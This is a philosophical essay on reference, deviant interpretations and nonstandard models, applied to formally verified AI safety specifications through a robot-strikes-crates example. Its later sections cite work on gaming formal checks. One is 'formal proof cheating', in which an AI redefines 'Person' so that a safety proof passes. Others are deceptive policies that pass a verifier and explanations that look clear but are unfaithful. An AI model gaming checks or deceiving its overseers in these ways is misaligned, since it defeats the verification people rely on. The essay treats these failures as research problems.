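When someone sees person a and says "person", light reflects from a's skin, an image forms on the speaker's retina, and signals travel through the speaker's brain. All of these events help cause the utterance. A causal theory has to explain why the word refers to a and not to the light or the image.

We could answer that "person" refers to the cause its various uses have in common. A speaker may see a, hear a's voice or feel a's hand, and the causal chains leading back from these encounters first meet at a. But they also continue further back, to causes such as a's parents. A theory that selects the last common cause before the chains divide does better, though it gives odd results in unusual cases. Lewis considers a brain in a vat whose experiences all come from a computer. On this theory, its word "Vienna" would refer to the part of the program that causes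 its uses of the word.

Even the right causal link leaves open what the word "person" applies to. When person a prompts someone to say "person", a is also an animal, a warm body and an object with a certain outline. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because a causes the utterance as a person but also as an animal. Speakers could settle the matter by intending the word for the kind "human being", but that brings descriptions back into the theory.

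Williams notes that even a causal theory may not settle whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits, their attached parts or brief stages of their lives, a problem Quine made famous. Whenever a rabbit prompts the word, so do its parts and a stage of its life. Some of these alternatives would hardly affect a safety rule. For example, if a robot must not strike any attached part of a person, it must not strike the person either. But if "Person" applies to everything with a human outline, the rule also covers statues of people.

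Numbers and sets raise a more basic difficulty. On the usual view they don't exist in space or time and don't cause anything, so the number 3 can't prompt a child to say "three" the way three apples can. It doesn't help to connect numerals with collections of objects instead, because nobody has encountered more than finitely many collections, and those encounters would have been the same whether or not the numbers included a nonstandard number c. A causal theory therefore doesn't exclude the nonstandard models of arithmetic. It also doesn't explain what "every subset of an infinite domain" refers to, since most such subsets have never affected anybody.

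### A permuted version of causation

Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, describes a puzzle that Field raised in 1975. Given a permutation of everything in the universe, we can say that e causes\* f if e is the image, under the permutation, of something that causes f. We can then define reference\* in terms of causation\*, just as a causal theorist defines reference in terms of causation. Reference and reference\* connect words with different things but give every sentence the same truth conditions. Dasgupta's objection to Lewis relies on a similar pair of relations.

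Field accepts that both reference and reference\* exist. He thinks we use "refers" for the first only by convention, just as we drive on one side of the road by convention. In his view, a theory of meaning must assign the right truth conditions to whole sentences, using relations we can explain without relying on the notion of meaning. Reference and reference\* both qualify. Williams adds that some conventions are better than others. A rule that made drivers change sides at midday would still coordinate traffic, but it would be perverse. Likewise, reference\* is needlessly complicated.

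This is reassuring for the robot's specification. If the permutation exchanges the people with the crates and the robot strikes a, "No person is struck" is still false, as it was when we applied that swap to the intended interpretation. The robot passes only if we use reference\* for "Person" and "Crate" but ordinary reference for "Struck". On that mixed reading the clause means that the robot strikes no crate. This gives the clause the wrong truth conditions, so the reading does not meet Field's requirement. But Field's answer assumes that only the truth conditions of whole sentences matter. Williams disputes this because he thinks the stable reference of words also helps to explain how we gain knowledge by inference.

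### Endless time and the word "finite"

In the 1990s Field proposed that facts about the physical world could help fix the meaning of "finite", even though numbers don't cause anything. Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, sets out the proposal in order to criticise it. It relies on two assumptions about events in time:

- However large a finite number we choose, there are that many events, each at least one second from the others.
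- If infinitely many events are all at least one second apart, they cannot have both an earliest and a latest member.

The assumptions are that events go on without limit and that no two are infinitely many seconds apart. Given these, there are finitely many φs exactly if we can pair each φ with its own event, where the events are at least one second apart and lie between an earliest and a latest one.

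The assumption about endless events ensures that large finite collections count as finite. If history lasted only 10¹⁸ seconds, there would be too few events to pair with a collection of 10¹⁹ things, so the collection would count as infinite.

The assumption about distance in time excludes nonstandard numbers. Consider a theory that combines set theory with both assumptions, and a model of it in which "event", "earlier" and "one second" keep their real meanings. Suppose the model contains a nonstandard number c. The theory proves that every number has finitely many predecessors, so in the model c does too. The model must therefore pair the predecessors of c with events that are at least one second apart and include an earliest and a latest event. But c really has infinitely many predecessors, so there would have to be infinitely many such events, which is impossible, and so the model can't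 contain c.

So every sentence about numbers, including every sentence of the form "this program halts", has the same truth value in all such models. Field does not think the account extends to the typical open questions of set theory. Pairing things with events helps to distinguish finite collections from infinite ones, but it doesn't determine which infinite sets of numbers exist.

Franzen objects that the physical assumptions themselves use the words "finite" and "infinite". Even if "event" and "one second" have definite meanings, "finite sequence of events" is no clearer than "finite sequence of numbers". Someone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning will therefore have the same doubt about the assumptions. Franzen concludes that Field has not identified any practice that gives the word its meaning. (He thinks "finitely many" does have a definite meaning, so his objection is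 only to the explanation.)

In *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, Field (1998) replies that the argument was meant for people who are confident that "finite" has a definite meaning but can't see how it could, not for people already convinced that it is indeterminate. The people he is addressing believe that our practice determines what we mean, that our practice with "finite" consists in accepting certain sentences, and that those sentences have nonstandard models. Field's proposal gives them something else that could make a difference, the real events to which our physical words refer.

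This is a good reply if the physical words already have definite meanings. But a causal theory of reference can't easily explain how they get those meanings, because events in the distant future have not caused anything we say. Speakers learn "one second later" from short intervals, but it has to apply in the same way to all of time. Physicists represent time by the real numbers, but this doesn't help, because the first-order theory of the real numbers also has models in which some numbers are infinitely far apart.

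Field's assumptions about time might also be false, and his explanation fails if time ends or if some events are infinitely many seconds apart. He concedes this and tries to show how we could accept the conclusion that "finite" is radically indeterminate. That is a serious drawback, because most people would not expect whether a program halts to depend on cosmology.

In *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory*, Berry argues that if we can refer definitely to physical possibility, then under some mild assumptions we can exclude nonstandard interpretations of our talk about numbers. She addresses philosophers who take Putnam's argument seriously for mathematics but not for science. Putnam would ask what fixes the meaning of "physically possible", as he did with "would have reported".

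Other philosophers have considered computers that could finish infinitely many calculations in a finite time by performing each one faster than the last. *Supertasks and arithmetical truth* argues that even these machines would not explain how arithmetical claims get definite truth values. Such a machine could check a claim about every number by testing each one in turn, but someone who doubts that "every number" has a definite meaning can also doubt that "a calculation for every number" does.

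### Eligibility

Lewis took his own constraint from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists but was not one himself. The constraint depends on what the possible referents are like. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, but some follow real similarities in nature, and Lewis calls these more *eligible* as referents. For Lewis, the correct interpretation best balances making our total theory true with assigning eligible referents to its words. Other philosophers call highly eligible referents "reference magnets".

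Eligibility comes in degrees, and Lewis places fundamental physical properties, such as mass and charge, at the top. Other things are less eligible the longer the definition needed to reach them from those properties. He ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, and the class of metal things above the class of green things. Cats and pencils require long definitions, but an arbitrary collection would require a far longer one. An interpretation also has to fit what people say, which is why they had a word for cats long before they had one for quark flavour.

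The constraint explains why we can have false beliefs about something and still be referring to it. Before Einstein, people believed that whether two events were simultaneous did not depend on the observer. Williams observes that we say they were wrong about simultaneity, rather than looking for some contrived property that their beliefs were true of.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about evidence. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. What makes "green" mean green and not grue?

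The truth values of our sentences need not determine what "green" refers to. Suppose there are as many unexamined green things as unexamined blue things, and take a permutation that swaps them and leaves everything else fixed. Under the push-through construction, "green" then refers to the examined green things and the unexamined blue things, which are exactly the grue things. The construction reinterprets "emerald" and every other word using the same permutation, so every sentence keeps its truth value, including "All emeralds are green".

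The two interpretations fit our sentences equally well, so which one is correct depends on their eligibility. The definition of "grue" is longer than that of "green" because it contains definitions of both "green" and "blue", plus a condition about who examines what. The other adjusted words also need longer definitions, so the ordinary interpretation is more eligible and therefore correct.

This comparison assumes that we start from the right vocabulary. Let "bleen" apply to examined blue things and unexamined green things. If we started from "grue" and "bleen", "green" would have the longer definition, "examined and grue, or unexamined and bleen". Lewis avoids this symmetry by holding that nature determines the vocabulary in which to measure definitions, so the difference between green and grue does not depend on which words we find simple.

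On Lewis's view, a word can refer to an unnatural property if that property fits our use of the word well enough to outweigh its lower eligibility. "Grue", for example, means grue because philosophers defined it that way and use it accordingly.

### Deviant readings that eligibility leaves

Williams explains why the constraint works well against permutations. We describe a permuted interpretation by starting from the ordinary one and adding the permutation, so the description is usually longer. But this doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. Some structures also have symmetries that make the two interpretations equally simple. For example, if we swap the complex numbers i and −i throughout, every algebraic truth about complex numbers stays true.

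Eligibility also does not help with the swapped reading of the robot's specification. That reading uses the same properties as the intended interpretation, so the definitions have the same total length, and it fits the clauses better once the robot has struck a. If these clauses were our total theory, the swapped reading would do better on Lewis's balance of fit and eligibility.

Adding the clause "Every person breathes" would change little, because "breathes" could stand for being wooden if the crates are wooden. Swapping people for crates requires unnatural properties only when the theory makes so many claims about people that we run out of natural properties that crates have.

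Williams also has a general argument that the balance between fit and eligibility can favour a deviant interpretation. He assumes that the total theory consists of everyday platitudes, that it is consistent, and that it could be true in a domain with only finitely many things. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Leon Henkin's method for building models shows that the theory has a model made entirely of numbers, say those below n. It doesn't start from the intended interpretation, so it needn't be more complicated.
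2. Since the model is finite, we can describe it by listing the numbers to which each predicate applies. Suppose this takes m logical connectives. The list doesn't depend on what the physical world is made of.
3. The intended interpretation assigns properties such as being human to our predicates, and defining these in terms of fundamental physics takes a very long formula.
4. Now imagine a world just like ours except that its counterparts of quarks consist of smaller particles, which may consist of still smaller ones. Each additional layer makes the definition of "human" longer. With enough layers, the intended interpretation needs more than m connectives.
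5. In that world the same platitudes are true on both interpretations, and the numerical one is simpler. People's names would therefore refer to numbers.

Williams calls such worlds *Pythagorean*, after the philosopher associated with the doctrine that everything is number. We can see how easily a small theory leads to this result by using the robot's four clauses. Let "Person" apply to 0 and 1, "Crate" to 2 and 3, and "Struck" to 2. All four clauses are true, and "x = 0 or x = 1" is much shorter than any definition of a person in terms of quarks. (Defining the numbers also has a cost, but that cost is the same however many layers the world has.)

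This is worse than indeterminacy, because the balance selects the wrong kind of interpretation. Williams finds it incredible that an extra layer of particles with no observable effects could make our names refer to numbers. He also sees no reason to be confident that our world has few enough layers to prevent this.

We could avoid the result by denying that all perfectly natural properties belong to fundamental physics. If biology also discovers some, "human" may have a short definition however far down the layers go. But then psychology and the theory of meaning might discover some too. If reference were one of them, we would no longer be explaining reference in other terms.

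### Did Lewis hold this view?

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis did not believe the theory that Williams attacks. At the start of *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis says he will follow Putnam in discussing language directly, although it would be better to begin with thought. In his other work, language depends on conventions. For example, people try to say "It's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect others to do the same. These conventions apply to whole sentences, and the beliefs and intentions behind them get their content from their typical causes and effects.

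According to Schwarz, naturalness plays only two small roles in this account. It extends meaning to sentences too long for anybody to use, and it helps to exclude bizarre interpretations of people's minds, such as one on which somebody who orders mushroom soup wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Schwarz thinks we could exclude most such interpretations without naturalness, by assuming that people generally want and expect the same sorts of things as we do.

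He also rejects the theory itself because it allows words to have secret meanings. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Being a member of the administration is the more natural property, so on this theory the word might refer only to members of the administration, without anybody knowing.

Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, takes the middle position that naturalness matters for Lewis, but only because it affects what it is rational to believe. Someone who has seen many green emeralds has good reason to expect the next one to be green, but not to expect it to be grue. A charitable interpretation therefore credits her with believing that it will be green. "Green" means green because speakers use it to express beliefs of this kind.

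Weatherson adds that the properties suited to such inferences may not be the ones closest to fundamental physics. Colours are easy to generalise about but have little to do with the basic laws. If he is right, further layers of structure beneath the quarks would not affect what "green" means.

Weatherson rules out the numerical interpretation by considering how people act on what they hear. When O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", Daniels walks to the fridge. His walk makes sense if the sentence is about beer, but not if it states a fact about a mathematical model. Michael Morreau suggested that the walk might be a reply in sign language to a mathematical remark. Weatherson answers that he and his family once left Lower Manhattan because the mayor had announced an evacuation before a hurricane, and that nobody would evacuate with an infant just to make a point about mathematics.

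Lewis's opening remarks in *Putnam's Paradox* strongly support Schwarz and Weatherson's reading of what Lewis believed. Williams, too, restricts his argument to the theory that the correct interpretation makes our platitudes true, and leaves open whether the version based on conventions has similar problems.

That version does not single out one referent for each word. Schwarz points out that there is no convention to mean London by "London", only conventions about whole sentences, so different assignments to the words may work equally well if they give every sentence the right truth conditions. Field reached a similar conclusion about reference\*. The swapped reading of the robot's rule gives the wrong truth conditions, because engineers who accept "No person is struck" would stop the robot when it moved towards a, which would make no sense if the rule protected only crates.

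## What each kind of addition does to an AI specification

Engineers can stop the robot when it moves towards *a* because they know what the rule means. A robot that works unsupervised has to apply the rule itself, using only its program and hardware. Putnam discussed a similar case in 1980, in which the machine was the brain.

### A language inside a machine

Psychologists at the time modelled the mind on the computer, supposing that the brain computes in an internal formal language, "mentalese", and uses it to represent the outside world. A predicate of mentalese must then apply to external things, just as "Person" has to apply to a and b. But according to procedural semantics, as AI researchers called it, understanding a symbol consists in having a program for using it. Putnam objected that a program refers only to what is inside the computer. The program can store the formula "Person(a)",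 compare it with another and delete it, but none of these operations involves anybody in the room.

He argued that if the program is all there is to understanding, no predicate of mentalese applies to a definite set of things, and if we think in mentalese, our concepts don't either. In his view, describing how the nervous system "transduces" information from the environment, for example by turning light into nerve signals, would just add more theory.

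A robot's transducers (its cameras and contact switches) are parts of the machine, not sentences about it, so it is not obvious that Putnam's objection to causal theories also applies to them.

### Should an AI reason in second-order logic?

In 2012 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the meaning of arithmetic in a series of posts on the website Less Wrong. In the dialogue *Logical Pinpointing*, one character tries to explain the numbers to a mathematician. His rules allow extra chains of "numbers" that don't start at 0, and the mathematician tells him he needs second-order logic to exclude them.

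The economist Steven Landsburg replied to Yudkowsky in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012). Yudkowsky had imagined a listener who understood logic but not numbers. Landsburg thought this was impossible, because anyone who understands logic knows what a proof is, and therefore what a sequence of steps is, which already involves knowing a lot about numbers. He also objected that the uniqueness theorem takes sets for granted. People studied numbers formally for millennia before they studied sets, so he saw no gain in explaining numbers by sets.

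Landsburg's main complaint was that second-order logic is not really logic. A computer can check a first-order proof, he wrote, but "no computer can do the same for second-order proofs". We have to understand what second-order sentences mean before we can tell what follows from them, so we can't use inference to give them their meaning. When a reader asked how mathematicians check such proofs, he answered that they think about what the statements mean and whether they make sense.

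Landsburg is right if a proof may use any step that is valid on the full semantics, because no program can recognise all such steps. But a program can easily check proofs that use only the standard rules and the comprehension axioms. In *First Order Logic*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Wehr (2013) called axiomatic type theories "just syntactic sugar" for first-order theories with several sorts of variable. (Type theories have variables for sets, sets of sets and so on.) This explains why a computer can check their proofs, but it also means that the proofs do not depend on the full semantics.

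Yudkowsky later asked whether an AI should reason in second-order logic. One advantage he saw was that the AI could learn induction as a single hypothesis instead of infinitely many axioms. This is a reasonable point about learning, but we could also program an AI to treat the first-order schema as one hypothesis. Readers with a background in logic pointed out that a machine that relies on a proof checker doesn't get the unique model that second-order logic seems to provide. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not yet know how to make an AI reason as if its set variables ranged over all sets.

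### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker accepts a finite list of formulas if every formula is a premise, an axiom of the logic, or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. With the usual rules and axioms of second-order logic, a sentence has a derivation that the checker accepts exactly when the sentence is true in every Henkin model of the premises.

The certificate therefore never uses the full semantics. An engineer may intend "all sets of steps" to cover every set, but the derivation is equally valid for a colleague who understands the phrase more narrowly. Second-order axioms let a verifier prove more, because comprehension gives it more to reason from, but first-order set theory lets it prove still more. ZFC proves every arithmetical sentence that the second-order axioms and comprehension prove, and it also proves that those axioms are consistent.

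The certificate also holds on deviant readings, which is harmless in itself. Suppose a verifier derives "No person is struck" from the premises that the robot strikes only crates and that nothing is both a person and a crate. The conclusion is true on every reading that makes both premises true. When the robot strikes a, the first premise is false on the intended reading but true on the swapped one. The derivation is still valid, and the engineers' mistake was to accept a premise that was false of their robot.

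A checker does not protect against changes to the definitions. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) describes "formal proof cheating", in which an AI system meets the formal criteria for a proof by altering the axioms or definitions. For example, a system asked to prove "No person is struck" could redefine "Person" to mean "wooden object". The checker would accept the proof, because every step follows from the new definition. This is much like adopting the swapped reading, except that it changes the text of the definitions, so engineers can detect it by comparing the file with the original.

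*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, reports another check, in which researchers collect several independent formal translations of the same informal statement and test whether they are logically equivalent. This can catch a careless translation. Suppose one translator writes "No person is struck" and another writes "Not every person is struck". If the robot strikes only a, the second sentence is true and the first is false, so the two are not equivalent. But logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same structures, so two translations that pass the test and use the same symbols both allow the swapped reading.

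### World models that are wrong about the world

In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier's guarantee is quantitative and may rely on a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should also err on the side of caution by including more effects than will occur.

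World models and models in the logical sense are different things, but they can fail in similar ways. Suppose the world model predicts that the robot will strike crate c, but the robot strikes person a instead. The predicted structure is isomorphic to the swapped reading, so a wrong prediction can produce the same false certificate as a wrong assignment of meanings.

Recent critics of the proposal focus on wrong predictions. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that if the world model is fundamentally misspecified, a policy can pass the verifier and still be "objectively catastrophic". For example, a deceptive policy can look optimal because the agent underestimates the risk of detection. The paper also objects that checking a fixed policy against a fixed world model does not guarantee that the agent will stay safe as it interacts with its surroundings. The first objection describes a limit the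 proposal already states, that its guarantee holds only relative to the world model. The second is more damaging, because a learning agent may not keep the policy that the verifier checked.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models from experience and build symbolic abstractions of them that a verifier can analyse. The agents would then detect and correct deviations from the specification as they operate. The paper cites research in which the learned abstraction's error can be measured. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* calls the difference between a world model and the world the *model gap*, and notes that a learned model narrows this gap but still needs testing against reality. It distinguishes this from the *requirement gap*, which remains when the formal requirements omit or misstate what people wanted.

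*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly separates validation, which checks whether the specified properties are desirable, from verification, which checks whether the system has them. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intentions into machine-checkable specifications is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline. All this work assumes that people know what a formal requirement means once they have written it. That is usually safe to assume of engineers reading their own specification, but less clearly so of the system that has to follow it.

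### The robot's room after each addition

Suppose the specification has the original four clauses, together with first-order axioms for numbering the robot's steps. The robot has struck a. We can now add any of the following:

- the second-order induction axiom;
- the written clause "x is a person if and only if the detector fires at x";
- a working detector, connected so that the robot's controller treats exactly those things at which the detector fires as persons.

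The written clause introduces a new predicate, "Fires". If "Fires" can stand for anything, each of the 24 earlier models yields exactly one new model, in which "Fires" stands for the same objects as "Person", so the number of models doesn't change. The clause "Every person breathes" quadrupled the number of models.

Connecting a detector that fires at a and b, by contrast, makes "Person" stand for a and b, so "Crate" must stand for c and d. If "Struck" can still stand for anything, the fourth clause allows it to apply to neither crate, either one, or both, which leaves four models. If we also connect a contact sensor, so that "Struck" stands for a alone, no models remain.

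| Added to the specification | Nonstandard step numbers | Models over a, b, c and d | "Person" stands for a and b | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | possible | 24 | 4 | remains |
| second-order induction, full semantics | excluded | 24 | 4 | remains |
| second-order induction, Henkin semantics | possible | 24 | 4 | remains |
| the written clause about the detector | possible | 24 | 4 | remains |
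| a connected detector | possible | 4 | 4 | excluded |
| a connected detector and contact sensor | possible | 0 | 0 | excluded |

The second-order axiom and the detector solve different problems. The axiom doesn't affect who counts as a person, and the detector doesn't respond to anything that depends on which numbers there are.

The written clause is true on the swapped reading because "Fires" can stand for the crates. Once the detector is connected, someone can still describe a structure in which "Fires" stands for c and d, but the controller does not use that structure. It applies the brake when it receives a signal, and the signal comes from a and b. The circuit illustrates Lewis's distinction between conforming to a constraint and making a statement of it true.

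### When the detector fires at a mannequin

Now put a mannequin, m, in the room. Suppose the detector fires at a and m but misses b, who is crouching behind a crate. The controller counts a and m as the two persons. If the robot strikes b, the contact sensor reports it correctly, but the controller detects no violation of the four clauses, so the robot passes the check again.

This is an ordinary error. Engineers can find it by testing the detector on mannequins and crouching people and counting its mistakes. They can then buy a better detector or add a second one that senses heat. No such test could reveal the swapped reading of a written specification, because that reading changes what the words stand for without changing the robot's behaviour.

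Ordinary errors can still be serious. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, explains how errors in observation can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. For example, if the robot stores b's position as "empty floor", it may plan a path through b long after b has stood up.

The detector doesn't have to pick out exactly the people, as long as it misses none of them. If it fires at a, b and the mannequin m, the robot will avoid all three, and nobody gets hurt. "No person is struck" is a rule about everything to which "Person" applies, so if it holds for a larger group, it also holds for the people in that group. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution for world models. But firing at the mannequin makes the clause "There are exactly two persons" false, so the counting clauses, which helped to narrow down the models on paper, would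 have to be removed.

### Does a running robot need an interpretation?

When the detector fires at a mannequin, we say it has made a mistake. But if "Person" got its meaning in the robot only from its connection to the detector, it would mean "thing that makes the detector fire". The mannequin would then be a "person", and the detector would have made no mistake. So something else must determine what the detector is supposed to detect.

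Putnam's remarks on procedural semantics suggest that people have to determine what the robot's symbols refer to. Suppose we run the robot's computer on a desk, with a simulator sending the signals the detector would have sent. Every step inside the computer is the same, but the signals no longer come from detecting people. The program therefore can't be what makes "Person" stand for a and b. Putnam concluded that "[w]e interpret our languages or nothing does", and on this view the robot's symbols mean what its engineers use them to mean.

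Putnam's argument can also support the opposite view. He thought it was a mistake to describe the entire use of a language and then ask for its interpretation separately. A robot's use of "Person" includes the detector that produces the signal, the brake that responds to it, and the work people keep the robot for. Once all this is described, there seems to be no choice of interpretation left to make. The robot brakes for people and not for crates, which makes sense if its rule protects people. Weatherson's argument about the beer in the fridge has the same form.

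An odd, permuted relation also connects the signal with the crates, as a critic such as Dasgupta could point out. We don't need to rule it out for safety, because it makes no difference to when the robot brakes.

The two views concern different questions. We can explain what an installed robot does without choosing an interpretation, because its hardware determines what it responds to. To judge whether it responds correctly, we need a standard, which has to come from the people who hold the robot to the rule because it can't come from the hardware. Those people already understand the word "person".

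Training does not change this. Suppose engineers train the detector on hand-labelled pictures, none of which shows a mannequin. The labels fit "human being" and "human being or mannequin" equally well. Lewis would say that "human being" is the more eligible meaning, but the trained detector need not follow it. Only someone who knows what the labels were for can say whether the detector should respond to mannequins.

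*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends tracing each observed failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, rather than automatically blaming the objective. It also warns that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe. Its safety depends on whether a system that optimises the specified criterion can violate the intended requirements. Having deviant models doesn't necessarily make a specification unsafe either, since every specification that is true of its subject has some, and most of them don't affect what a robot does.

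### Language models as judges of a specification

Some recent systems ask a language model whether a predicate such as "harmed a person" applies to a record of an agent's behaviour. If the model works only with text, it has no detector that responds to people. It learned "person" from other words, and permuting the referents of all those words would not change the truth value of any sentence in its training text.

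Young's *What is Harm?* (2025) cites Emily Bender and colleagues' description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that mimic human text without understanding it. Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2026) makes a similar claim about Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. He thinks the model learns which revisions count as compliant but not what the principles mean.

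Spizzirri's contrast between knowing which answers comply and understanding the principles is less clear than it seems, because it depends on what else understanding requires. A model that has learned too little might classify the training examples correctly but get unfamiliar cases wrong, which we could discover by testing it. But if it got every case right and someone still denied that it understood the principles, we would be back to Putnam's problem of a language whose use is complete but which still lacks an interpretation.

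People also learn many words from text, so the lack of sensors is less decisive than it looks. Putnam noted that textbooks may well be the main cause of our beliefs about electrons, though we don't take "electron" to refer to textbooks. Gareth Evans dealt with this problem by restricting which causal chains count toward reference. On Putnam and Kripke's account, someone can refer to electrons without ever having detected one, because she intends to use the word as others do and they cooperate in fixing its reference.

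A language model's words have a history of this kind, since its training text came mostly from people who used "person" for people. It is doubtful that the model intends to preserve their usage, but perhaps it doesn't need to. A railway timetable has no intentions, but "London" on it refers to London because of how people produce and read timetables. Engineers likewise ask the model their question in English and treat its "yes" as an answer in English, so the swapped reading is no more of a threat than when they ask a colleague.

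The answer may still be wrong. The report "the robot struck the figure by the door" doesn't reveal whether the figure was a mannequin, so a model that has only the report has to guess. A camera would help, much as the heat sensor helped the detector. For safety, the model's error rate matters more than whether its words refer.

### Recent claims that specification is impossible

Two recent papers argue that nobody can fully specify harm or human values. Their conclusions sound like Putnam's, but they start from different premises.

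Young uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain we are about O, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's main theorem is that I(O; I) is less than H(O) whenever harm is external to the specification. The proof, in outline, is that a perfect specification would determine O completely, but O contains information that is not in I because harm is external.

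This assumes what it sets out to prove. Something can be external to a description and still be fully determined by it. In the robot's original room, suppose the robot is equally likely to strike any of the 16 possible sets of objects, and harm occurs exactly when it strikes a or b. This happens in 12 of the 16 cases, so H(O) is about 0.81 bits. On the intended reading, "No person is struck" classifies all 16 cases correctly, so I(O; I) is also about 0.81 bits and no information is missing. On the swapped reading, the sentence's truth depends only on whether the robot struck c or d, which is independent of whether it struck a or b, so I(O; I) is zero. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, and the same sentence scores 1 or 0 on it depending on what "Person" stands for.

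Young could reply, surely correctly, that real harm is much more complicated than being struck by a robot. People disagree about whether economic damage counts as harm, and Young's example of a hospital that must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries has no obvious answer. But these are facts about harm, and no theorem of information theory establishes them.

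Young also defines a *semantic entropy*, which is greater than zero whenever a word has more than one possible meaning, and conjectures that this alone makes guaranteed alignment impossible. Young argues that because O has some entropy, a specification can't capture all the information in it. But a coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a written record of the result captures all of it. Semantic entropy is still a useful way to describe disagreement about a word, but it has little to do with deviant models, because it depends on how likely people are to mean each thing by the word, and nobody means crates by "person". Another of Young's conjectures appeals to Löb's theorem, a result related to Gödel's, but this theorem is about what a system can prove about itself, not what its symbols refer to.

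Spizzirri relies on three philosophical claims. Facts about what people choose do not imply what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure, so no single ranking can represent them all. Any fixed statement of values will eventually fail to fit the new situations that powerful AI systems create. He thinks these problems reinforce one another, because solving any one would require solving the others. He concludes that optimising towards a formal statement of values limits how reliable alignment can be, though he accepts that such methods are useful below that limit.

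None of these claims is about models in the logical sense, and they would be just as plausible if every word had a definite reference. We may know exactly which acts are choices and which are sacrifices of liberty without knowing which choices people ought to make. Conversely, even if everybody agreed that the robot should avoid hitting people, its specification would still have a swapped reading.

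The third claim is the most closely related to reference. Spizzirri imagines that designers train a system to value "transparency", by which they mean giving clear explanations of its reasoning. The system later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect what goes on inside it. "Transparency" could now mean clear explanation or faithful explanation, and the original training did not distinguish them. Both meanings are natural, unlike the swapped reading, and people might sincerely disagree about which one they had in mind.

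Once designers notice the difference, they can describe both meanings in English and choose one. Spizzirri objects that such updates only turn "a static trap into a moving trap", because running the system will create further ambiguities. He may be right that no revision will be the last. But people have always revised laws this way, and the danger with AI depends on how much harm a system can do before anybody notices that a word has come to fit two different things.
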